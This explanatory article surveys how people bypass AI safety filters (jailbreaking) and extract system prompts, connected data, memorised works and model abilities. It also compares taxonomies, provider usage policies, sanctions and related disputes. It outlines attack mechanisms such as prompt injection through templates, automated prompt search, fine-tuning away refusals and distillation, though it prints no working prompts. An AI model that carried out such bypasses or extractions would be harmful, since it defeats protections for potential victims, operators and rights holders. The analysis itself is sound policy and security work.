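# Bypassing AI safety filters and extracting proprietary information through prompts: threat, rules and disputes

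## What bypassing a filter and extracting content by prompt mean

Companies that develop large AI models build in measures to keep the models from producing certain output, such as instructions for making weapons. Bypassing a safety filter, commonly called jailbreaking, means giving a model input meant to get that output anyway. Extracting proprietary content means using input to obtain something that belongs to someone other than the user, such as an app maker's hidden instructions, a confidential document, a copyrighted book, or the model's own abilities, which a competitor can copy by training on its answers. The two acts often go together, because a model may refuse to repeat its instructions until someone finds a way around the refusal. But either can happen without the other, and they harm different people. The companies forbid both. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024),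 for instance, lists circumventing safety filters among threats to the security of services, and violating intellectual property under illegal activity.

### How a prompt reaches a model

A prompt is the input, usually text but sometimes an image or sound, that a person or program gives a model to respond to. The models at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A person can type a prompt into a chat app such as ChatGPT, and a program can send one through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software make requests of another. Most businesses that add AI to their products use an API. The provider is the company that develops a model and offers it to others, and an operator is a business that builds an app or service on that model.

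The operator usually writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, in ordinary language, on the model's role, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. The user normally doesn't see this prompt. The app puts it before whatever the user types, and the model receives both as one text.

OpenEvidence, which runs a medical question-answering service for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) illustrates the problem with a simple bot that reports on customers' orders. The bot's system prompt is a template that tells the model to give the status of the following order, with a gap for the order number. When the user types a number, the app inserts it into the gap to complete the instruction. If the user instead types a command that overrides the template and demands another customer's account data,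 the app inserts that command into the same gap, and the model may carry it out.

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from the data they work on, but language models don't do this reliably. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many of the weaknesses of LLM apps to this fact. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form that expects a name. The operator wants the system prompt to take priority over the user's words, but nothing in the format of the text enforces this.

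Today's apps also give the model much more than instructions and questions. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a company's documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. An agent, a model that can use tools and act on the results, also receives descriptions of those tools. The model receives all this alongside the user's words, but the user doesn't see most of it.

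### Three layers of safeguard

The innermost safeguard is trained refusal. Initial training on raw text gives a model a wide range of abilities, including some the provider would rather not offer. The provider then trains it further on examples of good answers and on human judgements of which of several answers is better. Among other things, this teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The training makes refusal likely but not certain, and the underlying knowledge usually stays in the model.

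That explains why wording alone can defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues sort manual bypass methods by the two weaknesses they exploit. The first is competing objectives. The same training that teaches a model to refuse also teaches it to follow instructions, and a prompt can set one aim against the other. The second is mismatched generalisation, which arises when a request takes a form that the model understands but that its safety training never covered. Some attackers automate the process by running a computer search over variants of a prompt, or by having a second model write and refine attempts, sometimes over a long conversation in which each step looks innocent.

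Classifiers are separate models that score the user's input, the main model's output, or both, and block or flag whatever looks forbidden. A classifier can catch a harmful answer even when the main model fails to refuse. But it can also be attacked, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it is meant to protect. To prevent theft of a system prompt, operators can use a simpler check, comparing each answer with the prompt's text before sending it.

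The outermost layer is account monitoring. Providers log activity, look for signs of abuse, and then restrict or ban the user or fix the weakness. Much of this happens after the abuse has occurred, but monitoring can reveal patterns that no check on a single message could, such as ten thousand unremarkable questions from one customer that together amount to systematic extraction.

All of this assumes that the provider runs the model. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it on their own computer, where the provider can't apply a classifier or close an account. They can also train the model to stop refusing, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also counts altering the weights as jailbreaking. The disputes over prompts mostly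 concern models that stay on the provider's servers.

The boundary of "safeguard" is also a little blurry at the other end. Vassilev and colleagues include system prompts among the technical restrictions that an attacker may try to circumvent. Read literally, this means a customer who gets a shop's returns bot to write a poem is a jailbreaker. Few people would worry about that customer, and the poem breaks no safety rule, but the operator has still lost control of what its product does.

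### What counts as a bypass attempt

The NIST glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Because the definition depends on intent, a failed attempt still counts as an attack. It doesn't specify the purpose of the restrictions, so it covers both a user who wants help making a nerve agent and one who wants swear words. Vassilev and colleagues explain this breadth by noting that restrictions differ from model to model, while the techniques for getting around them are much the same whatever the user wants.

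MITRE adds that the output must be something the model is supposed to withhold. On this view, a bypass attempt needs both a forbidden goal and a way around the safeguard, which helps distinguish it from some things people confuse with it.

A forbidden request made openly is not a bypass attempt. Someone who asks in plain words for a recipe for explosives and gives up when refused has broken the provider's rule about content and triggered the safeguard, but has not tried to get around it.

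A safeguard can also wrongly block a harmless request, which is known as a false positive. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, and the model refuses. She explains that she works on a ward and asks again. Rewording a question to get past a refusal sounds like a jailbreak, but the safeguard was never meant to keep this answer from her. However, a person with bad intentions can also claim to work on a ward, and the logs of the two conversations would look identical.

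Authorised testers also try to get forbidden output from a system. This is called red teaming, which the NIST glossary defines as a structured effort to find flaws in a system, often by using an attacker's methods. A red-teamer's prompts may match an attacker's word for word, but the red-teamer has permission. Independent researchers who test in good faith without asking for permission fall between the two.

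Neither the nurse's purpose nor the tester's permission appears in the text of a prompt. A definition based on intention therefore makes sense for a rule but is hard to enforce by reading messages.

### Prompt injection in security and in court

The term "prompt injection" causes much confusion. Security engineers use it to name a mechanism. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party. In the direct form, the user types the rogue instruction. In the indirect form, someone else plants it in a web page or document that the model later reads, and the user is often the victim. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* makes the same distinction. The result can be a wrong answer, a leaked file or an action that nobody requested.

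Even among engineers, the meaning of "prompt injection" has changed. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks. According to SC Media, it tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023, and by 2025 had widened the term to cover direct and indirect attacks as well as instructions in images and other media. OWASP's latest definition, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether from a malicious actor or a legitimate user, which means a person can commit a prompt injection by accident.

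The OpenEvidence complaint defines prompt injection as a cyberattack in which bad actors disguise malicious inputs as ordinary ones to make a system reveal proprietary information. Nobody could do this by accident under this definition. OpenEvidence alleges that a co-founder of Pathway used another person's medical credentials to open an account and then tried dozens of times to obtain the system prompt. The complaint contrasts this with benchmarking, in which a company tests a competitor's product through its normal answers. It compares benchmarking to buying a rival's soda and tasting it, and prompt injection to sneaking onto the premises for the recipe.

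An engineer would describe the alleged conduct as direct prompt injection aimed at prompt extraction, without judging whether it was wrong. The complaint calls prompt injection "not standard, ethical, or legal", which makes wrongdoing part of the term's meaning when that is what a court would have to decide. It is clearer to use "prompt injection" only for planting instructions that a model then follows against the wishes of its operator or user, and to call a user's attempt to obtain a system prompt "extraction".

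### What a prompt might reach, and who owns it

If anyone owns a system prompt, it is the operator who wrote it. MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* describes such prompts as "valuable intellectual property", and OpenEvidence claims that its own is a trade secret shared with only a few staff. MITRE's *Discover LLM System Information* adds a security reason to guard them. It treats learning a model's instructions as reconnaissance, since an attacker who knows them can write better attacks. But OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", and that attackers can work out many of its rules just by using the app. 0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of flaws in AI models, also rates prompt extraction as low severity.

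Documents and data connected to the model have a wider range of owners. A company's bot may draw on its own manuals, on articles licensed from a publisher, and on records about customers, who have an interest in their privacy whoever owns the database. MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* also mentions information from other users of the same model. Extracting this material may not involve bypassing a filter, because there may be none in place. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a user can sometimes get the rows of a database or the text of a PDF just by asking, even though the operator meant the model only to summarise them.

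A model can memorise passages of its training data and reproduce them nearly word for word. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who gave models one sentence of a *New York Times* article and drew out further fragments step by step. Any rights the provider has in the model don't make it the owner of the article. Memorised works belong to rights holders, such as authors and newspapers, who usually have no relationship with the user and may have none with the provider. Training data also contains email addresses and telephone numbers, so a complaint may come from a private individual with no copyright to assert.

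The model's abilities are the content that the provider itself wants to protect. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Each answer may be one that any customer could get, but together the answers transfer the model's abilities. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often withhold or summarise it, partly because it would make good training material for a copy. Distillation differs from what the NIST taxonomy calls model extraction, which means learning a model's internal design or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have recovered one layer of commercial models this way, using only queries, but a competitor who wants the abilities doesn't need that layer. Abilities are the hardest of the four kinds of content to call property, because the owner exposes them in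 every answer it sells.

### How public taxonomies class these acts

Four public classifications cover filter bypass and extraction, and they differ mainly because they were made for different readers. OWASP writes for people who build apps. OWASP (2026) replaced its 2025 list of the ten main risks in August 2026. A vote among practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents determine the rest, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by a company that sells security software. The list has no separate entry for jailbreaking. Bypass attempts come under Prompt Injection, in first place, while extraction falls under three other entries. Sensitive Information Disclosure is second. Unbounded Consumption, in sixth place, includes the theft of intellectual property by cloning a model. Hidden Context Exposure, in eighth place, replaces the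 2025 entry on System Prompt Leakage and also covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents and anything else that the app shows the model but not the user. Because the entries classify flaws for developers to fix, they don't settle whether a user who found one did wrong.

ATLAS, from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, is organised around the steps an attacker takes. It has separate but linked entries for jailbreaking, extracting a system prompt and causing a data leak. MITRE describes jailbreaking as a means to a further goal, which may be obtaining harmful content, obtaining hidden information, or using tools that the model should not have operated for that person. Under this scheme, bypassing a filter is often the first step in extracting content.

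The NIST taxonomy, whose latest edition dates from March 2025, sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and comes closest to the distinction between bypassing and extracting. It classes bypassing as "misuse enablement", the deliberate circumvention of the owner's restrictions on the system's use. Extraction falls under "privacy compromise", which Vassilev and colleagues define as unauthorised access to "restricted or proprietary information" that is part of the system. The name is slightly misleading, since a company's trade secrets are not private in the way a patient's records are. The definition also assumes that the information is proprietary and the access unauthorised, although both points are often disputed when the information is a system prompt.

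For *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, collected 191 cases from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024. They divided misuse into exploiting a model's capabilities, which means using a working system for bad ends, and compromising the system itself. Jailbreaking, prompt injection and model extraction are forms of compromise. Intellectual property infringement counts as exploitation, along with impersonation and forged evidence, because a model that writes out someone's book is doing what it normally does. In their account, a jailbreak dismantles the safety mechanisms altogether, whereas a prompt injection steers the answer to one query. The other taxonomies do not make this distinction, and it fits poorly with bypasses that work for one question and fail on the next.

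Most of the compromise tactics in that dataset came from researchers' demonstrations, not real attackers. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that press reports are a weak basis for a count, since covert misuse rarely makes the news. The finding is also more than two years old.

### One conversation, three classes

Suppose a telephone company runs a support bot on a provider's model. In one session, a user asks for the bot's hidden instructions, then for another customer's file, and finally for a poison recipe, which the provider's rules forbid. The table gives the closest class for each request, assuming the user is trying to get around whatever blocks it.

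| Request | OWASP | MITRE | Vassilev and colleagues | Marchal and colleagues | Whose interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Hidden Context Exposure | Extract LLM System Prompt | Privacy compromise (prompt extraction) | Prompt injection | The operator |
| Another customer's file | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM Data Leakage | Privacy compromise (data extraction) | Prompt injection | The other customer, then the operator |
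| Forbidden recipe | Prompt Injection | LLM Jailbreak | Misuse enablement (jailbreak) | Jailbreaking | Possible victims, then the provider |

The harm the first request does to the telephone company depends on what the company wrote in the bot's instructions. If it wrote only that the bot should be polite and keep to telephones, it loses almost nothing. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide to the new OWASP category, describes a hypothetical support bot whose instructions contain the internal code for premium customers. An attacker who reads the code can pose as a premium customer.

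The customer whose file the user requests next isn't part of the conversation and may never hear of it. The operator is a victim but also partly to blame, because the bot can hand over the file only if the app lets the model open every customer's file and relies on it to decide who may see which. OWASP advises against this design and recommends running access checks in ordinary software outside the model, where the wording of a prompt can't affect them.

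The poison recipe isn't proprietary, because nobody in the story owns it. The interests at stake are those of the people the poison might kill and, secondarily, those of the provider whose safeguard is involved. A user who asks outright and accepts the refusal breaches only the content rules, so the last row of the table doesn't apply. If the user disguises the same request and tries again, it becomes a bypass attempt.

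## The providers' view: trying to bypass safeguards is misuse in itself

The user who disguises the request for poison and tries again breaks a separate rule against circumvention at every large provider, even if the model refuses again. Providers already forbid asking for the recipe, but they need this rule partly because their other policies don't cover every attempt to override a model's training. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 developers' rules for a Stanford research centre, distinguishes acceptable use policies, which limit what users may do, from model behaviour policies, which limit what the model will do and usually go much further. Many developers, for example, train their models to answer politely but don't forbid users to produce rude text. Under these two policies alone, a person who tricked a model into rudeness would override its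 training without breaking any rule. A ban on circumvention makes the model's limits binding on the user as well.

### The wording of the bans

OpenAI states its ban in the fewest words. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing" in the same list as terrorism, weapons development and the promotion of self-harm. The list also includes real-money gambling, so OpenAI doesn't necessarily consider everything on it as grave as terrorism. The policy doesn't define either phrase, and neither mentions intent. Both were already in the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users outside Europe, also prohibit bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", but as a form of disrupting the service, in the same entry as getting around rate limits. OpenAI therefore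 treats the same act both as a danger to people and as interference with its product.

The ban on unsolicited testing covers people whom a ban on circumvention might miss. A researcher who tries to get past a filter, fails, and reports that the filter held arguably hasn't circumvented it, but has still tested it without an invitation. OpenAI can lift some restrictions for partners case by case, and each exception covers only the partner, use and conditions that OpenAI approved.

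Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a longer and more careful clause, under which users may not "intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" in the company's products without its prior authorisation. Anthropic gives the example of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs, and names jailbreaking and prompt injection. The clause is in a group of rules on platform abuse, which also cover stolen payment cards and opening a new account after a ban. Anthropic also forbids using its products to get around the guardrails of other companies' services, which seems to cover asking its model, Claude, to write a jailbreak for a competitor's model.

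Google lists circumvention among threats to security. It prohibits "generating or distributing content that facilitates" the circumvention of safety filters, and gives manipulating the model as an example. Read literally, this rule covers producing and spreading jailbreak prompts as much as using them. Google's enforcement page also lists attempts to circumvent safety protections among the behaviour that suggests misuse, so the policy clearly applies to users. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where a large public benefit outweighs the harm. No other provider compared here has such a broad list of exceptions, but Google decides when they apply and doesn't explain how to ask for one.

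The French company Mistral has tightened its rules. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* (2025) already prohibited bypassing moderation mechanisms, as well as "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". But its *Usage Policy* (2025), which took effect on the same day in November 2025, had no clause on filters. By May 2026 the company had added one. Under this clause, archived in ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and Circumvention Prohibition*, users "shall not try to circumvent security protections and AI safety filters". Neither the clause nor the ban on testing mentions permission, although the consumer terms allow written authorisation for other things, such as building Mistral's models into another product.

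Mistral's 2025 usage policy doesn't apply to the open models that people download and run themselves. Users may also switch off the output filters Mistral provides for some products if they take sole responsibility for the output, but bypassing a filter that is still on breaks the rules.

Groq, which runs other developers' models on its own chips, goes furthest in one respect, because a plain request for something forbidden breaks its rules even if there is no safeguard to bypass. Its *Acceptable Use & Responsible AI Policy* (2025) prohibits intentionally circumventing safety mechanisms, "if any", and also prohibits prompting models to act in a way that violates its policies. Operators pass similar rules on to their own users. GitLab, which sells tools to software developers, bans attempts to circumvent the safety filters of its AI features in its *Acceptable Use Policy*, as well as intentionally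 driving those features to respond in a way that violates the policy.

SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok models, forbids "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) and tells users not to circumvent safeguards unless they belong to an official red team or have written consent.

The table compares the six providers. "Probably" means that the clause describes an act, such as instructing or prompting a model, that a user can complete without getting the forbidden output.

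| Provider | Is an attempt enough? | Does the wording require intent? | Permission and exceptions | Sanctions | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Case by case, for specific partners | Warning, suspension, closure | Yes |
| Anthropic | Probably | Yes | Prior authorisation | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension, termination | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Educational, documentary, scientific, artistic or public-benefit grounds, at Google's discretion | Notice, then restrictions on AI products or the Google account | Yes |
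| Mistral AI | Yes | Not beyond "try" | None stated for bypassing | Immediate suspension or termination | Yes, by email |
| Groq | Probably | For circumvention, but not for prompting against policy | On request, for lawful business or research use with adequate safeguards | Investigation and unspecified enforcement | None stated in the policy |
| SpaceXSI | Probably | No | Official red team or written consent | Action up to suspension or termination | None stated in the policy |

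### From a warning to a ban

The first thing a user usually notices is a blocked answer, which is not a penalty. Anthropic tells users that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy, so a mistaken refusal of a harmless request won't in itself count against the user. Anthropic doesn't explain how it treats a second, reworded attempt.

The mildest sanction is a warning. On its help page about account warnings, OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safety filters, content restrictions or other safeguards as one reason for a warning. The warning leaves the account open, but further violations can lead to closure. Anthropic warns businesses that use its API when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds. A business with thousands of users may therefore receive a warning because many of them made one attempt each.

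The next sanction is throttling, which means slowing an account down or capping how much it can send. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) also reserved the right to adjust the safety settings of a user's product, an intermediate step missing from the sanctions in the company's current policy.

A suspension can be temporary, whereas termination closes the account permanently. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI may extend a ban to a person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Google notifies a user by email or within the product once it has confirmed a violation. After repeated violations, it may restrict the person's use of its AI products, their Google account, or both. Restricting the Google account is a much heavier penalty than restricting the AI products for someone who keeps years of email and photographs there.

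None of the providers promises to take these steps in order. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) that it considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation and the user's past violations. Mistral's terms let it suspend or terminate immediately. The stated standard of proof also varies. Google describes what it does after confirming a violation, while Anthropic may act when it suspects one.

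Providers report users to the authorities for reasons other than the bypass itself. The clearest is sexual material involving children, which OpenAI and SpaceXSI both report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Anthropic also reports cases in which a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral's policy of June 2026 is to report all actual or suspected material of this kind and close the account. OpenAI also notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. If the user in the poison example named a victim and a date, OpenAI would have grounds to call the police because of the plan, whether or not the user had disguised the request for the recipe. Mistral keeps the widest discretion, as its 2025 policy allows it to report any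 violation "where appropriate". That could in principle include a bypass attempt with no other offence.

Much of this was private a few years ago. Klyman cited a 2023 index in which only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification for enforcement. Today OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all publish their sanctions and a way to appeal. Explanations for individual users have improved less. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify people with details and reasons.

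Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received about 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *Transparency Hub* (2026). Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but that isn't an error rate for bans in general, because the number of appeals was less than 4% of the number of bans. The figures also don't show how many people lost an account for jailbreaking, because Anthropic doesn't divide the total by cause and also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to prompts, such as signing up from a country it doesn't serve.

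### The case for forbidding the attempt

The providers don't set out their full reasoning in one place, but their rules and public statements contain most of it. OpenAI holds that capable models need "safeguards proportionate to the risks they pose" before deployment. A company that has trained a model able to help with a cyberattack can keep it private or offer it to the public with that ability blocked. Someone who gets past the block is using a product that the company never agreed to offer. On this view, bypassing the block is wrong even if the user only wanted to see what would happen, much as it is wrong for a hotel guest to pick the lock of the staff office even if they take nothing.

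In June 2026, the discovery of a bypass led to every customer temporarily losing access to two Anthropic models, including people who had never tried to bypass anything. Amazon researchers had found a potential way around the guardrails of Anthropic's new model Fable 5 that yielded information about software security vulnerabilities. Amazon took the finding to Anthropic first, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from the model, only days after its release, as Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported. The order also covered a second model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer to comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping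 US Order* (2026).

Anthropic's response complicates the argument. The company objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people use. It added, in a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*, that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company was in effect admitting that every leading model has some weakness of this kind. If so, release has to depend on bypasses being rare, narrow or hard to find rather than on safeguards being perfect, and a rule against looking for bypasses is one simple way to keep them rare. The rule will do little to stop a determined criminal, but as Klyman points out, most users are not bad actors, and a clear policy can dissuade them even when enforcement is patchy.

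Another reason to ban the attempt itself is that a user's motive is hard to determine. Lawyers usually distinguish intention from motive, and "intent" can mean either. A provider can often infer intention from a transcript, because a person who disguises the same refused request in five different ways is plainly trying to get past the refusal. But the transcript may look the same whether the motive is curiosity, research or murder. OpenAI sends flagged conversations to trained staff partly because automated systems may miss "intent or nuance", though the staff have only the user's words and account history to go on. If providers allowed bypassing for good reasons, anyone could claim to have one. That is probably why even the clauses that mention intent, Anthropic's and Groq's, depend only on whether the user meant to bypass something, not on why.

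A working bypass also rarely stays with the person who found it. A provider's customers all use the same few models, so a prompt that defeats a safeguard for one may defeat it for all until the provider fixes the weakness. People who find such prompts like to publish them. In December 2025 the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit had closed a forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT, under a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. A hobbyist with no interest in weapons can thus save someone who wants them most of the effort of finding a bypass. The risk of spread is a strong reason to forbid publishing a bypass, and Google's wording about distributing content fits it well. It is a weaker reason to forbid a private attempt, and no reason to punish someone who takes a discovery straight to the provider, as Amazon did.

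Finally, an attempt to bypass safeguards is evidence of what an account is for. Police have reason to stop a man who is trying the doors of parked cars before he finds one unlocked. OpenAI makes a similar point about violence, noting that a message that looks harmless may be part of a worrying pattern within one conversation or across several. A rule that applied only after a model had produced something dangerous would apply too late, because the provider can't take the answer back.

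How strongly a jailbreak attempt indicates harmful intent depends on how many of the people who try one want to hurt somebody. Suppose one in ten thousand does. An attempt would then justify a closer look and perhaps a warning, but banning everyone who made one would mean banning 9,999 harmless people to stop one dangerous person. None of the providers compared here publishes the real proportion. Repeated attempts are stronger evidence, because most curious people presumably give up sooner than someone with a goal, and this is a good argument for starting with a warning. The case for prohibiting attempts is therefore much stronger than the case for closing an account over a single one.

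### Rewording, fiction and curiosity

The nurse from the previous section, who explains that she works on a ward and repeats her question about painkillers, is a hard case for these clauses. She knows a safeguard stopped her and changes her wording to get past it. Under OpenAI's three words she has arguably circumvented a safeguard, and under Mistral's clause she has certainly tried to. Requiring intent doesn't clear her either, because she meant to get past the refusal. Anthropic's example of instructing the model "to produce harmful outputs" helps her, since a safe maximum dose isn't harmful. But Anthropic gives that as only one form of bypassing, so its text doesn't clear her completely. None of the six policies includes a sentence allowing users to clarify a harmless request after a refusal, which would resolve the question.

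Fiction is harder to judge, because a novelist and someone who wants to build a bomb may both ask for a scene in which a character builds one. OpenAI aims to allow fictional, historical and political discussion of violence while leaving out detailed instructions. That is a sensible test for the output, since a scene can be convincing without containing a procedure that works. But it leaves unclear whether a novelist who asks for more technical detail after a refusal is circumventing safeguards. Google's artistic exception might cover the request, if Google chose to apply it. The providers leave no room for doubt about sexualising minors, which Anthropic forbids "including in fictional settings".

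Users who try a jailbreak out of curiosity have the least protection. Someone who pastes a jailbreak prompt from the internet into ChatGPT to see whether it still works has both attempted a bypass and carried out an unsolicited safety test, in the ordinary meaning of the words. OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic won't by itself lead to permanent account closure, but this person has done more than discuss one. These clauses don't plainly forbid merely asking how jailbreaks work, though asking for a working example comes close to violating Google's ban on generating content that facilitates circumvention.

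Broad or undefined terms make these cases worse. PiunikaWeb also reported that the social network X had changed its terms, effective January 2026, to forbid jailbreaking, prompt injection and "prompt engineering" intended to override safety controls. Prompt engineering usually means wording a prompt carefully to get a better answer, and companies hire people to do it. Only the reference to overriding safety controls keeps X's rule from covering ordinary skilled use. SpaceXSI's ban on "adversarial prompting" has no such qualification, and the company doesn't define the term.

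It is also unclear whose restrictions count. OpenAI refers to "our" safeguards, which suggests that it means its own filters and not, say, a shop's instructions to its returns bot. Anthropic's policy extends to people who use other companies' products built on Claude, and it covers "restrictions" as well as guardrails, but only those established within Anthropic's products. A customer who persuades the returns bot to write a poem has probably broken neither OpenAI's rule nor Anthropic's. If the shop has terms like GitLab's, the customer may not have broken those either, because they protect safety filters, and an instruction to discuss only returns is not really a safety filter.

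## Why providers, operators and rights holders want extraction forbidden

A shop loses very little if a customer talks its returns bot into writing a poem, but it loses more if the customer obtains the bot's hidden instructions or another shopper's address. Bans on circumvention may not help, because a bot sometimes reveals such information on the first request. Providers deal with extraction in other clauses, under headings as different as privacy, illegal activity and platform abuse. Together, these clauses cover operators' instructions, documents and data connected to a model, works the model has memorised, and the model's own abilities. Providers write all the clauses, although only the model's abilities are theirs to protect.

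### Which clause protects what

Anthropic's usage policy has the clause that best fits a stolen customer file. *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the policy's latest update was due to take effect on 12 November 2026. The policy forbids users to collect, solicit or gain access to private information without permission, including health records and "confidential or proprietary data". A user can break this rule without bypassing anything, and the word "solicit" suggests that asking is enough even if the bot refuses. The clause probably also covers an operator's hidden instructions, if the operator keeps them confidential. It doesn't make clear whose permission counts, so a user may say that the bot handed over the file when asked, and the operator will reply that the bot had no authority to do so.

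Anthropic separately forbids users to "infringe, misappropriate, or violate" a third party's intellectual property rights. Lawyers usually talk about infringing a copyright and misappropriating a trade secret, so this clause can protect both a memorised novel and a secret system prompt. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit breaking into someone else's system and attempting to infringe intellectual property in a single item, and its consumer terms forbid violating "anyone's rights". All these clauses depend on what rights the law recognises, so someone who gets a model to recite a novel that is out of copyright breaks none of them, and neither does a novelist who extracts her own book to see whether the model has memorised it.

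Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), the contract for businesses that get its models through a cloud company or reseller, contain what looks like the broadest ban on extraction, but read literally, it hardly restricts extraction by prompt. Customers may not "use any method to extract any content" from the products other than outputs. The contract defines output as whatever the product returns in response to the customer's input, excluding only the model's weights. A system prompt that the model reproduces is therefore an output, as is a memorised chapter or an answer that a competitor uses for training. On this reading, the clause protects weights and code from someone who gets at them by other means. Mistral's consumer terms are a little wider, since they forbid extracting content except as the products permit.

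OpenAI's consumer terms also prohibit reverse engineering, which means working out how a product is built by studying it. The ban covers the "underlying components" of OpenAI's own services, so it doesn't obviously protect an operator's instructions. The corresponding clause in OpenAI's *Business terms* names "model extraction or stealing attacks". The consumer terms also forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", whatever the output contains. This rule makes bulk collection a breach without proof of its purpose, but it also seems to prohibit a subscriber from running a script to save her own chats.

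OpenAI's most detailed clause concerns the model's abilities. Since 20 November 2026 its usage policies have forbidden customers to use its models or outputs to make training material for models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for its own. Besides copying answers, the ban covers using an OpenAI model to score a rival model's attempts at a task so that the good ones can be rewarded in training, a common training method. It also applies to contractors who prepare such material for somebody else, and to customers who collect outputs in an ordinary evaluation and later use them for such training. Research, benchmarking and product development are still allowed within those limits.

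Anthropic's equivalent rule is broader, forbidding the use of outputs to train any AI model without prior authorisation, even one that doesn't compete with Claude. Both companies also restrict resale. Anthropic bans unauthorised proxies, and OpenAI now requires intermediaries to get approval before offering direct access to its models. These restrictions support the ban on distillation because, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes, some developers buy access through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts.

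A separate OpenAI clause forbids attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, or "protected reasoning", through unauthorised access, reverse engineering or circumvention of safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines this reasoning as the model's "internal record for working through a task". Asking a model to explain its answer probably doesn't break the rule, since an explanation written for the user isn't that record. But the boundary is hard to see from outside. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lists requests for step-by-step reasoning among distillers' common methods but acknowledges that people also make them for benign reasons.

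The table shows whom each clause mainly serves.

| Clause | What it protects | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: access to confidential or proprietary data | Connected documents and data, and probably system prompts | Operators and the people in their records |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI: infringing others' rights | Memorised works, and system prompts that are trade secrets | Rights holders and operators, then the provider |
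| Mistral AI: reuse of web search content | Articles and images found on the web | Rights holders |
| Mistral AI: extracting anything but outputs | Weights and code | The provider |
| OpenAI: reverse engineering | Components of the model and service | The provider |
| OpenAI: automated extraction | Any data or output | Mostly the provider |
| OpenAI: training substitutes | The model's abilities | The provider, and the public if copies lack safeguards |
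| Anthropic: training any model | The model's abilities | The provider, and the public if copies lack safeguards |
| OpenAI: protected reasoning | Hidden reasoning | The provider, and the public if copies lack safeguards |

### What operators and rights holders stand to lose

An operator can rent the same model as all its competitors. Its advantage may come from the instructions its staff refined over months of testing and the documents they wrote, chose or licensed. A rival that extracts these can charge less because it has no investment to recover. OpenEvidence made essentially this argument with its comparison to a soda recipe.

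This argument is stronger for protecting documents than for protecting instructions, because a competitor can infer many of the instructions by using the app. An operator that licenses a database of medical articles has paid for it, and the publisher presumably licensed it on the understanding that users wouldn't take whole articles. Neither can get the text back once it leaks. Operators may also have to pay for a leak. Mistral's partner terms require a business customer to cover the claims that third parties bring against Mistral over the customer's own products and data.

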